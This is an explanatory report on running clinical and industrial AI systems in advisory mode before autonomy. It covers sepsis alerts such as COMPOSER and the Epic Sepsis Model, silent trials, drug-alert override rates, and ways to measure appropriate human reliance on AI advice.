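# Advisory deployment before autonomy: whether AI recommendations are followed, ignored or overridden in hospitals and industry

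## What advisory mode is and what it is meant to achieve

In advisory mode, an AI system recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. Hospitals use it to warn staff about patients who may be getting worse and to suggest drug doses. Process plants use it to suggest machine settings to operators. Many organisations run a new system in this mode before they consider letting it act by itself. Staff can then stop its mistakes, and the log of recommendations and responses may later help the organisation judge whether staff still need to check the system's decisions.

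A warning about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a typical case. In December 2022, two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health, which together see about 100,000 patients a year, switched on COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps from score to treatment. Every hour, the software computes a score from vital signs, laboratory results and other data in the patient's electronic record. If the score passes a threshold, the next nurse to open the patient's chart sees a warning that lists the factors that contributed most to the score. The nurse can select "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately", and can message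 the physician from inside the alert. The physician then decides whether to order blood cultures, fluids or antibiotics. Once the nurse has answered, the alert stays off for that patient for 8 or 12 hours, depending on the answer.

The score therefore affects treatment only if two people act on it. A furnace operator shown a suggested temperature setpoint has a simpler task, with one number to judge and one control to move.

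### Silent running, advisory mode and autonomous mode

Before the San Diego nurses saw any alerts, a team of physicians reviewed the model's output on live patients and adjusted its timing. This was a form of silent running, in which a system produces and logs recommendations on live cases, but the people handling those cases don't see them. A run with reviewers is strictly silent only if the reviewers are not treating the same patients. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for this, including "silent trial" and "shadow trial", and says its uses include choosing alert thresholds and testing workflow.

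Silent running can expose failures that tests on old data miss. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for detecting obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney behind a blockage, in infants. In development it had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it ranked an affected infant above an unaffected one nine times in ten. On live cases the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format all differed between the development data and the live cases. After corrections, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

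Practice since then has been uneven. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported AUC and similar technical measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against the patients' actual conditions. There are still no formal guidelines for these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A supplier's statement that a system "ran silently for six months" therefore means little until someone explains who verified the outputs and against what.

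In autonomous mode, the system carries out its own decisions within set limits, without a person approving each one. The standard medical example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a system made the screening decision without a specialist reading the images. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. The trial dates from 2018 and tested a narrow task.

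Engineers often place such arrangements on the scale set out by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing that action, and rates how far a machine performs each. Selecting an action has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 it ignores the person. Advisory mode corresponds to levels 4 and 5. Autonomous mode begins at level 6, where nobody has to approve each action. Silent running is level 1 for the staff, even though the computer is working out of their sight. COMPOSER fits the scale a little awkwardly, since it automates the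 gathering and analysis of data but leaves the choice of treatment almost entirely to people. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the scale predicts how people perform in complex work, and the National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* objects to its assumption that more automation must mean less human control. The scale is still a convenient way to state who approves an action, though it does not measure how carefully that person checks.

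### Protection

The case for having a nurse review COMPOSER's alerts in San Diego rests largely on the number of false alarms. The hospital set the model's threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. At that setting, earlier work had found a positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) of 20.1%, so software that ordered antibiotics on every alert would treat about four patients needlessly for each one who needed the drugs. A nurse who looks at the patient can prevent much of that. The nurse may also have private information, meaning facts available to the person on the spot but not to the system, such as that a patient's pulse began racing during a painful procedure. But the same threshold leaves one sepsis case in five without an alert, and those patients depend on staff noticing the illness unprompted.

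Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez points out, so they cannot judge whether a system's estimates hold up across a whole population. The San Diego team therefore recalculated the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. Reviewing the log this way protects patients because it can reveal a slow decline in the model's performance that a nurse handling one or two alerts a month would never see.

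*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on control rooms and flight decks, describes a more basic difficulty. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the company installed it because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the system's decisions to accept. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". The objection is strongest when the person cannot assess the problem independently, as when a furnace optimiser processes dozens of variables at once, and weaker when a nurse can examine the patient.

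Checking advice also has drawbacks. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. In medicine, Sánchez notes that a clinician may be legally liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a correct one.

### Evidence, and why it conflicts with protection

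The second purpose of advisory mode is to find out whether the system could act alone. This requires evidence of what happens when its recommendations take effect without human review. But advisory mode exists to provide that review, and when people reject or change a recommendation, they can't observe what would have happened if it had taken effect as given.

Suppose a furnace operator rejects a suggested temperature setpoint because it looks likely to damage the lining. The furnace never runs at that temperature, so the log records the override but can't show whether it prevented a costly repair or merely wasted fuel. These missing outcomes will tend to cluster in the unusual or dangerous situations where operators step in, which is also where someone considering autonomy most needs to know how the system would have performed.

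Following a recommendation can also distort the record. Boussina and colleagues counted a patient as septic if there were signs of organ dysfunction together with a suspected infection. They identified a suspected infection by a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. A physician may order both because of the alert, so a nurse who passes the alert on makes it more likely to count as correct. If the nurse dismisses it and nobody takes a culture, the same alert may count as false. However, prompt treatment might prevent the organ dysfunction and make a timely, correct warning look like a false alarm. Which of these effects is larger can't be determined from the log alone.

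Patient outcomes have a similar limitation. In the five months after the alert went live, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model projected without it. This was a before-and-after comparison without randomisation, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Even taken at face value, the result reflects nurses, physicians and software working together, so it supports keeping the alert but doesn't show that the software could safely order treatment.

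An organisation could try to avoid the conflict by telling staff to follow every recommendation, which would produce a clean record but remove the protection. Running the model silently, so that its advice influences nobody, measures the model better but doesn't show how people will respond once they see the output. That is a reason to run a silent stage before an advisory one, as *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) proposes for drug choice in a common heart-rhythm disorder. Its six stages include silent evaluation, followed by a study of how clinicians use and override the advice, then a randomised trial and continuing surveillance. None of them hands prescribing over to the system. Advisory mode is the final stage for many medical tools, and an organisation that intends to go further has to plan for evidence that ordinary advisory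 use will not supply.

### Responses to a recommendation

A person follows a recommendation if they see it and do what it proposes, and overrides it if they see it and choose something else. They ignore it if it appears on the screen but they do not read or consider it. People often follow a recommendation only in part. For example, a furnace operator might move the setpoint half as far as suggested, or a physician might order the recommended blood test but not the antibiotics.

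Real logs don't fit these categories well. In San Diego, about 55% of responses were "will notify MD immediately", which comes closest to following the recommendation. "No infection suspected" is an override. "Treatment/workup in progress" is neither, because staff had started to act before the nurse answered. Nurses chose no option for 5.9% of alerts, though they may have read and acted on some of these. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, an editorial on the project, cites the 5.9% as a sign of remarkable buy-in among nurses. But that figure excludes alerts that nurses answered with "no infection suspected", so it is a poor measure of how often nurses disagreed with the model.

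The nurse's click also records an intention, and someone else decides on treatment. In Boussina and colleagues' example of an 80-year-old man, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse chose to notify the physician and 14.5 hours if the nurse saw no infection. Notifying the physician may have sped up treatment. But nurses may also have escalated the patients who looked ill, whom a physician would have treated sooner anyway, and the statistical adjustment for age and severity cannot fully rule that out.

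None of these labels shows whether the response was right. People can reject correct advice or accept wrong advice, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley gave these failures the names researchers still use, disuse for neglecting automation that would have helped and misuse for relying on it too much. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. All of this equipment acted by itself, whereas a recommendation has no effect until someone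 acts on it, so the examples apply only partly to advice.

### Four mechanisms behind the failures

Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many alerts of little value that they pay less attention to all of them, and so ignore correct warnings along with false ones. To prevent this, the COMPOSER team designed the software to mark a case as indeterminate when the patient's data look too unlike the cases it learned from. The average nurse received only 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses' responses stayed steady throughout the study, though it lasted five months, which is a short time in which to judge fatigue.

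Algorithm aversion also leads people to reject good advice, and it can develop after very few errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, introduced the term for their finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. The effect appeared even when people had watched the algorithm outperform the human. Their subjects were choosing whose forecast to use, which is quite different from working a shift with live alarms. Still, the finding matters for the advisory stage because it is designed to show the system's mistakes to the people who will have to work with it.

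Automation complacency has the opposite cause. People check a system less because it has usually been right. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. She doubted that making operators keep a log would help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same doubt applies to a button that acknowledges an alert. A higher positive predictive value should relieve alert fatigue, but it would also give staff more reason to stop checking.

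Automation bias means letting automated advice replace one's own assessment. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021), which introduced COMPOSER, named it as one of three major barriers to the wider use of such models. Automation bias concerns the decision itself, whereas complacency concerns how closely someone watches the system. A physician with automation bias may start antibiotics because of a false alert, or may fail to consider sepsis in a patient for whom no alert appeared. The log records the first error as a recommendation followed but has no entry for the second, so a site has to look for errors of the second kind among the patients the system never flagged.

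## Counting what happens to each recommendation

If a hospital found that staff followed 64% of an AI system's recommendations, it still wouldn't know whether the system had changed anything, because staff might have done much the same without it. To find out, the hospital needs to record what staff do when they can't see the advice, before the display goes live for everyone. After that, it needs to track each recommendation from the screen to what the person eventually did, and have experts judge whether a sample of the advice was right.

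### Silent running and baseline agreement

Baseline agreement is how often people choose what a system recommends without seeing its recommendation. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* reports baseline agreement for HemaGuide, which advises on the care of patients with blood cancers. For a month, HemaGuide produced recommendations the day before each meeting of the tumour board, the specialists who decide on treatment. The board met without seeing the recommendations. Of 92 consecutive cases, 64 met the study's criteria, and the board's decision matched HemaGuide's recommendation in 53 of those 64 (82.8%).

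If the hospital then displayed the advice and the board followed 83% of it, the display would have made no visible difference. The baseline is also imprecise, because 64 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 90%. The match rate measures only agreement, so it doesn't show whether the board and the system were right when they agreed, or which of them was right in the other 11 cases.

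Evaluators have to decide what counts as a match before they start counting. For example, a physician may choose the recommended drug at half the dose, or a furnace operator may set a temperature three degrees from the one the system would have suggested. A looser definition raises both the baseline and the later figure, which does little harm as long as evaluators use the same definition for both.

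A silent run also shows whether the system is fit to display at all. *The silent trial* reports that the kidney model described earlier labelled all 523 kidneys in its first silent run as obstructed, although only 136 were. The developers traced most of the failure to image files saved in a different format. They fixed this, retrained the model and ran it silently on 711 more kidneys. Any site that changes its model after a silent run needs a second run, because the old baseline is based on recommendations the system no longer makes.

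Accuracy is one of several things to check at this stage. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* also lists whether the required data arrive reliably, whether more are missing than in the development data, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system unworkable. A British evaluation of AI for chest X-rays, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hid the AI's outputs from radiologists, reviewed them afterwards and used the results to choose the system's settings.

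There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, so a site has no standard protocol to follow. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) screened 628 records for *Clinical AI Beyond Development* and found only 18 empirical studies of what happens to clinical AI after development. The silent evaluations among them varied in method. A hospital that relies on a supplier's silent trial may well find that nobody recorded the baseline agreement.

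### How much the advice changed

Suppose a system runs silently over 1,000 cases, and in 550 of them staff happen to do what it would have recommended. The site then turns the display on, and over the next 1,000 cases 640 actions match. The log will show an acceptance rate of 64%. But about 550 of those actions would have matched anyway, so the advice could change only the other 450, and it changed about 90 of them:

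(agreement with advice shown − baseline agreement) ÷ (1 − baseline agreement) = (0.64 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 0.20

The advice therefore changed about 20% of the decisions that were open to change, after subtracting any that moved away from it. For example, if 30 actions that would have matched the advice no longer did once it was displayed, then 120 others must have moved towards it. With 1,000 cases in each period, the 95% interval for the net figure runs from about 11% to 28%, and it is wider if a few people make most of the decisions.

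By the same reasoning, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own decision. When the two coincide, nobody can tell which the person relied on. Applying this definition requires each person's own decision in each case, whereas a silent run supplies only a group average.

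The calculation also assumes that the two sets of cases are alike, which they may not be if the silent run took place in summer and the advisory stage in winter, or if the site hired new staff in between. Showing the advice to some staff while the system keeps running silently for the rest is safer. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, report on a trial that did this in 15 primary care clinics in 2021 and 2022. The software recommended drugs, blood tests and specialist advice for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It used fixed rules, not a learned model, but the counting is the same for both. The investigators randomly chose which physicians would see the alerts. For the others, the software generated the alerts without displaying them.

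Physicians who saw the alerts placed and signed matching orders 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% for those who did not. By the formula above, the alerts changed about 23% of the decisions that were open to change. Randomising by physician was sensible because a physician who sees the advice for one patient may remember it with the next. A plant with a single furnace can't randomise by operator in the same way, because each shift inherits the settings of the last. It could instead turn the display on and off in alternating weeks and discard the data from the first hours after each switch.

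### From the display to the action

The alert log from the same trial looks much worse than the 49.9%. Physicians overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and deferred another 14.6% to the next visit. Accepted orders went into a basket for signature, and physicians signed only about a third of them. For the blood test, physicians placed an order from 28.2% of alerts and signed 32.5% of those orders, so about 9% of alerts led directly to a signed test order. A report could give the acceptance rate for this test as 28% or 9%, depending on whether the writer counted orders placed or orders signed.

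Much of the gap between clicks and actions came from timing. The alert appeared when the physician opened the patient's chart, often before the two had spoken, and the physician could not continue without responding. The most common reason for an override was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", which physicians chose for 22.7% of all alerts. They could then take the reading and prescribe the recommended drug a few minutes later, outside the alert. Other physicians overrode the alert with comments such as "done" or "already discussed". The mismatch went the other way in four cases, when a physician apparently signed a drug order from the alert by mistake, and one patient later found a blood pressure drug on their list that they had never taken.

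For these reasons, the log needs several entries for each recommendation:

- the recommendation itself, the version of the system, and the time
- whether the screen displayed it, and to whom
- whether the person opened it
- the response and any reason given
- what the person did within a fixed period, wherever they recorded it

Samal and colleagues could compare clicks with actions because the record showed whether an order matching the recommendation was placed from the alert or elsewhere. Recording whether a message was opened helps to separate overridden recommendations from ignored ones, though people can open a message without reading it.

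Partial compliance needs its own entry. For 11 of the trial's alerts, the physician chose "will order different dose", which was logged as an override even though the physician may have accepted the drug. For numerical advice, researchers often use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the AI's. The usual calculation divides that shift by the gap between the person's initial answer and the advice. If an operator planned to run a furnace at 1,500 degrees, the system suggested 1,520 and the operator chose 1,510, the weight of advice is 0.5. Recording only whether the operator accepted the suggestion would lose that information.

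### Why override rates are hard to compare

The override rate is the share of displayed recommendations that staff did not follow, but studies differ in the denominator they use. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) divides the alerts that staff did not accept or acknowledge by the alerts presented to them. At Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, the record system generated 51.1 million alert events in hospital care in the first half of 2023. In 92.7% of them, the alert was passive or did not appear. Even if staff had dismissed every alert that interrupted them, the override rate over all events would have been only about 7%. The eight alerts with the most overrides had rates of 86% to 99% when calculated over displayed alerts.

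Repeated alerts also distort the override rate. If an alert appears five times for one patient and the physician acts on the fifth, the override rate is 80% per alert and zero per patient. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017) developed its own measures because no validated ones existed, and it treated alerts repeated within the same year as potentially uninformative. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue for counting decision-support alerts separately from bedside-monitor alarms because the two come from different sources and call for different responses. A published "alert" rate that combines them is of little use to a ward or a control room.

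A high override rate does not by itself indicate fatigue or error. The Mayo alert with a 99% override rate asked staff to verify a patient's home medications, and it appeared whenever a physician reached that step before the pharmacist had finished, so dismissing it was often sensible. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that reviewers judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. Staff often have private information, so the 2017 study did not conclude that lowering the override rate would reduce the number of bad overrides.

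### Right advice and wrong advice

A site can't assess safety without knowing which recommendations were wrong. Suppose site A displays 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Staff follow 630 of the right ones and override 270. They follow 60 of the wrong ones and override 40. Altogether they override 310, so the override rate is 31%. They catch 40 of the 100 errors (40%), and 40 of their 310 overrides catch an error (13%).

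Site B uses a system that is just as accurate, and its staff also override 31% of the advice.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 630 | 680 |
| Right advice overridden | 270 | 220 |
| Wrong advice followed | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40 | 90 |
| **Override rate** | 31% | 31% |
| **Share of wrong advice caught** | 40% | 90% |
| **Share of overrides that caught an error** | 13% | 29% |

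Staff at site A miss six times as many errors as staff at the other site, but a manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the two sites apart. Staff at site A caught 40 of the 100 errors, and they would have caught about 31 by overriding 31% of the recommendations at random. They overrode 30% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell right advice from wrong.

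Few sites can have experts judge every recommendation, so most have to use a sample, and how they draw it affects the result. Reviewers at site A who examined only the overrides could find that 13% of the overridden recommendations were wrong, but they would miss the 60 wrong recommendations that staff followed. If they instead drew 100 followed and 100 overridden recommendations, they would expect to find about 9 wrong ones in the first group and 13 in the second. If they simply pooled the two groups, they would calculate that staff caught 13 errors out of 22, or 59%. This is much too high, because overrides make up half the sample but only 31% of all recommendations. The reviewers have to scale each group back to its real size, 690 followed and 310 overridden, to get a figure close to 40%. They should also judge each recommendation without knowing what staff did with it and, where possible,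 check it against the later outcome.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Site A's figures give two measures that researchers use for appropriate reliance: over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people follow (60% here), and under-reliance, the share of right advice that they reject (30%). Neither measure shows whether the advice influenced anyone, because a nurse who follows a wrong recommendation may have been about to make the same mistake.

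Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by asking people to decide first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise. They left out cases in which the first decision and the advice agreed, and defined two ratios for the rest. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people adopted the advice when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people kept their first decision when it was right and the advice was wrong.

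Suppose site A's staff had written down their own decisions before seeing the system's advice. Of the 900 cases where the recommendation was right, they had already made the same decision in 600 and kept to it. In the other 300 they had been wrong, and they adopted the advice in only 30. Of the 100 cases where the recommendation was wrong, they had first decided correctly in 50 and kept to that decision in 40. In the other 50 they had made the same mistake as the system. The totals match the table above, but the measures now differ widely.

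| Measure | Calculation | Site A |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 690 ÷ 1,000 = 69% |
| Switch fraction | Changes to match the advice ÷ initial disagreements | 40 ÷ 350 = 11% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 270 ÷ 900 = 30% |
| RAIR | Right advice adopted after a wrong first decision ÷ all such cases | 30 ÷ 300 = 10% |
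| RSR | Right first decision kept against wrong advice ÷ all such cases | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |

Staff followed wrong advice 60 times, but it led them away from a correct decision only 10 times. The larger problem was that they almost never changed a wrong decision when the system's advice was right. An organisation that looked only at the 60% might train its staff to be more sceptical, which would make them even less likely to accept correct advice.

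Papers also use different denominators for the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates it over initial disagreements, as in the table. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe it as a percentage of decisions, which would turn site A's 11% into 4%. They reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance. Thirteen measured over-reliance, ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. The same formulas can be used in a hospital or a plant, but the values from these experiments may not apply there.

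Asking for a first decision also takes time, and it may make people more reluctant to change their minds. A ward could hardly require it for every alert, but it could do so for a random sample of cases or in training sessions that use past cases, and rely on a silent comparison group for the rest.

The separate measures are most useful when a site changes how it presents the advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with the help of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the written specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the overall advice more often, although the experimenters had arranged the cases so that agreement made the advice no more likely to be right. When the conclusions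 conflicted, seeing them made no difference. A site that introduced such a display could report a higher acceptance rate although its staff were no better at spotting errors.

Guo and colleagues object to counting right and wrong responses at all, because such counts give a trivial error the same weight as a serious one. The counts also don't distinguish people who follow advice too often or too rarely from people who follow it at about the right rate but in the wrong cases. Suppose an operator and a system disagree 100 times, and the system is right in 80 of those cases. If the operator follows the system 80 times, which is the right number, but picks the cases at random, the operator will be right about 68 times, 64 by following good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice. An operator who followed the system every time would have been right 80 times.

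Their method compares the operator with an ideal decision-maker who uses the same information as well as possible. If that information were enough to sort every case correctly, the ideal score would be 100, which is 20 points more than always following the system. The operator loses no points by following the system too often or too rarely, but loses 32 by choosing the wrong cases to follow or override. That loss is 1.6 times the 20 points that human judgement could have added. This operator needs better information about when the system is likely to be wrong, because advice to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not address the cause of the loss.

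## What to expect in hospitals: medication and sepsis alerts

Hospitals have published figures on physicians' responses to prescribing alerts for more than twenty years, and many report that physicians override nine alerts out of ten. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules. When a physician orders a drug, the software checks it against a database of interactions, allergies and dose limits, and interrupts the order if it finds a conflict. Sepsis models such as COMPOSER instead estimate the risk of sepsis from the patient's data. But their alerts reach the same staff through the same record system, and staff who dismiss most of the system's alerts may well dismiss these too.

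### Where the range of 49% to 96% comes from

Papers often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. The range comes from a literature review first published in 2006, which van der Sijs (2009) reprinted in her doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The review's override rates come from nine studies published between 2000 and 2004. The 49% is the lowest rate in a five-year record of allergy alerts at a Boston teaching hospital, where the rate rose to 73%. The 96% is for medium-severity drug interaction alerts in Boston primary care.

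Some of the rates in those nine studies were lower still. At one teaching hospital, physicians overrode 27% of the most serious overdose alerts. In Montreal they overrode 35% of interaction alerts, though van der Sijs suspected that the software there had categorized some interactions separately. Two decades after these data, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) still quoted override rates of 49% to 96% in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*.

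A later search, which ran to 2019, happened to produce nearly the same range. The 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* had override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. They varied a good deal within each type of alert, as did the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
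| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63%–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56%–96% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–97% | 44%–89% |

With ranges this wide, a hospital can't tell from the literature whether its own override rate of 85% is a problem. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) cites a newer systematic review of allergy alerts that found override rates of 44% to 97%. At the researchers' own hospital, at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023.

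Many of the Alabama alerts gave prescribers little reason to change the order. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned a related one. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Prescribers also overrode 98.8% of the alerts for patients with no record of having had the drug, so known tolerance can't fully explain the overrides. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. These rates would presumably differ more if prescribers weighed each alert on its merits. Physicians told the researchers that they often anticipate a false alert and select a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default one, so the logged reasons are poor evidence of what they were thinking.

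Override rates are similar at other hospitals. Physicians overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Physicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts of all types, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The software there produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs physicians ordered for inpatients.

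*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that physicians in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011. The practices had already screened out the less important alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) is therefore too sweeping when it puts the override rate for interaction alerts consistently above 90%.

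Most overrides do no visible harm. In three of the early studies that van der Sijs reviewed, an adverse event followed between 2.3% and 6% of overrides. Two of them also assessed whether the events were preventable, and found that preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other. However, Masud and colleagues cite research that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of an adverse drug event.

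### Alerts that physicians mostly accept

In a study by Massmann and colleagues, physicians at Sanford Health, an American hospital group, accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (62.6%) warning that a patient's genes could make a drug riskier. The study ran from May 2020 to December 2024. People with certain variants of a gene called CYP2C9 break down ibuprofen, meloxicam and some other anti-inflammatory drugs slowly. The drugs then build up in the body and may cause side effects such as bleeding in the gut. When a physician orders one of them for such a patient, an alert describes the risk and offers naproxen as an alternative.

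Acceptance was 96% in emergency care, 86% for hospital inpatients, 48% in primary care and 43% in rheumatology, though the emergency and rheumatology figures come from only 75 and 112 alerts. Much of the difference probably depends on whether patients were already taking such a drug. Physicians accepted 96.1% of alerts when the patient had no earlier prescription for one, 70.8% when the last prescription was more than 409 days old, and 25.1% when it was more recent. The researchers chose 409 days because it separated accepted from overridden alerts well in their data, so the split will probably be less clear at another hospital. Even after the researchers adjusted for earlier prescriptions, the odds of an override were 2.7 times as high in primary care as elsewhere.

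This kind of alert is most useful when a drug is first prescribed. The physician may well not know the patient's gene variant, has no evidence that the patient tolerates the drug, and can easily prescribe something else. If the patient has already taken meloxicam for months without trouble, the physician has a reason to doubt the warning, and following it means changing an established treatment. Physicians at Sanford responded very differently in these two situations, whereas prescribers in Alabama overrode almost every alert, whether or not the patient had taken the drug before.

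The design of the Sanford alert also raised its acceptance rate. The alert removes the drug by default, so a physician who clicks through in a hurry may be counted as accepting, whereas a hurried click in Alabama produced an override. The most common response (43%) was to drop the drug and order nothing in its place. Another 15% were orders for a different type of painkiller, such as an opioid. Half of those orders came from standard order sets, and the researchers think physicians would probably have placed them anyway. The 62.6% acceptance rate therefore overstates how often the alert changed a physician's mind, but even after a generous correction it would be far above the rate for allergy alerts.

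### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, which makes hospital record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation, in which they independently tested the model on their own patients. The model flagged 18% of all hospital patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It also identified only 7% of the septic patients whom clinicians had missed. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis, so staff would need to evaluate eight patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic replied that each health system needs to set its own threshold to balance missed cases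 against false alarms.

Results from later tests of the first version varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston in 2023. The model alerted on 7,183 of them, about 20 a day, and 550 of those patients developed sepsis within six hours, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any point in the hospital stay raises that to 31.4%, or 2,253 visits, but in 1,126 of these the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

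Late alerts were part of a larger problem with the first version. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which physicians place when they already suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model couldn't distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026), the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases when researchers used data from the whole stay, but in only 53% when they used data from before a blood culture was ordered.

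Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26% across sites. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so one that suits one hospital could be badly wrong at another. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so hospital staff who want to apply these findings need to know which version they have.

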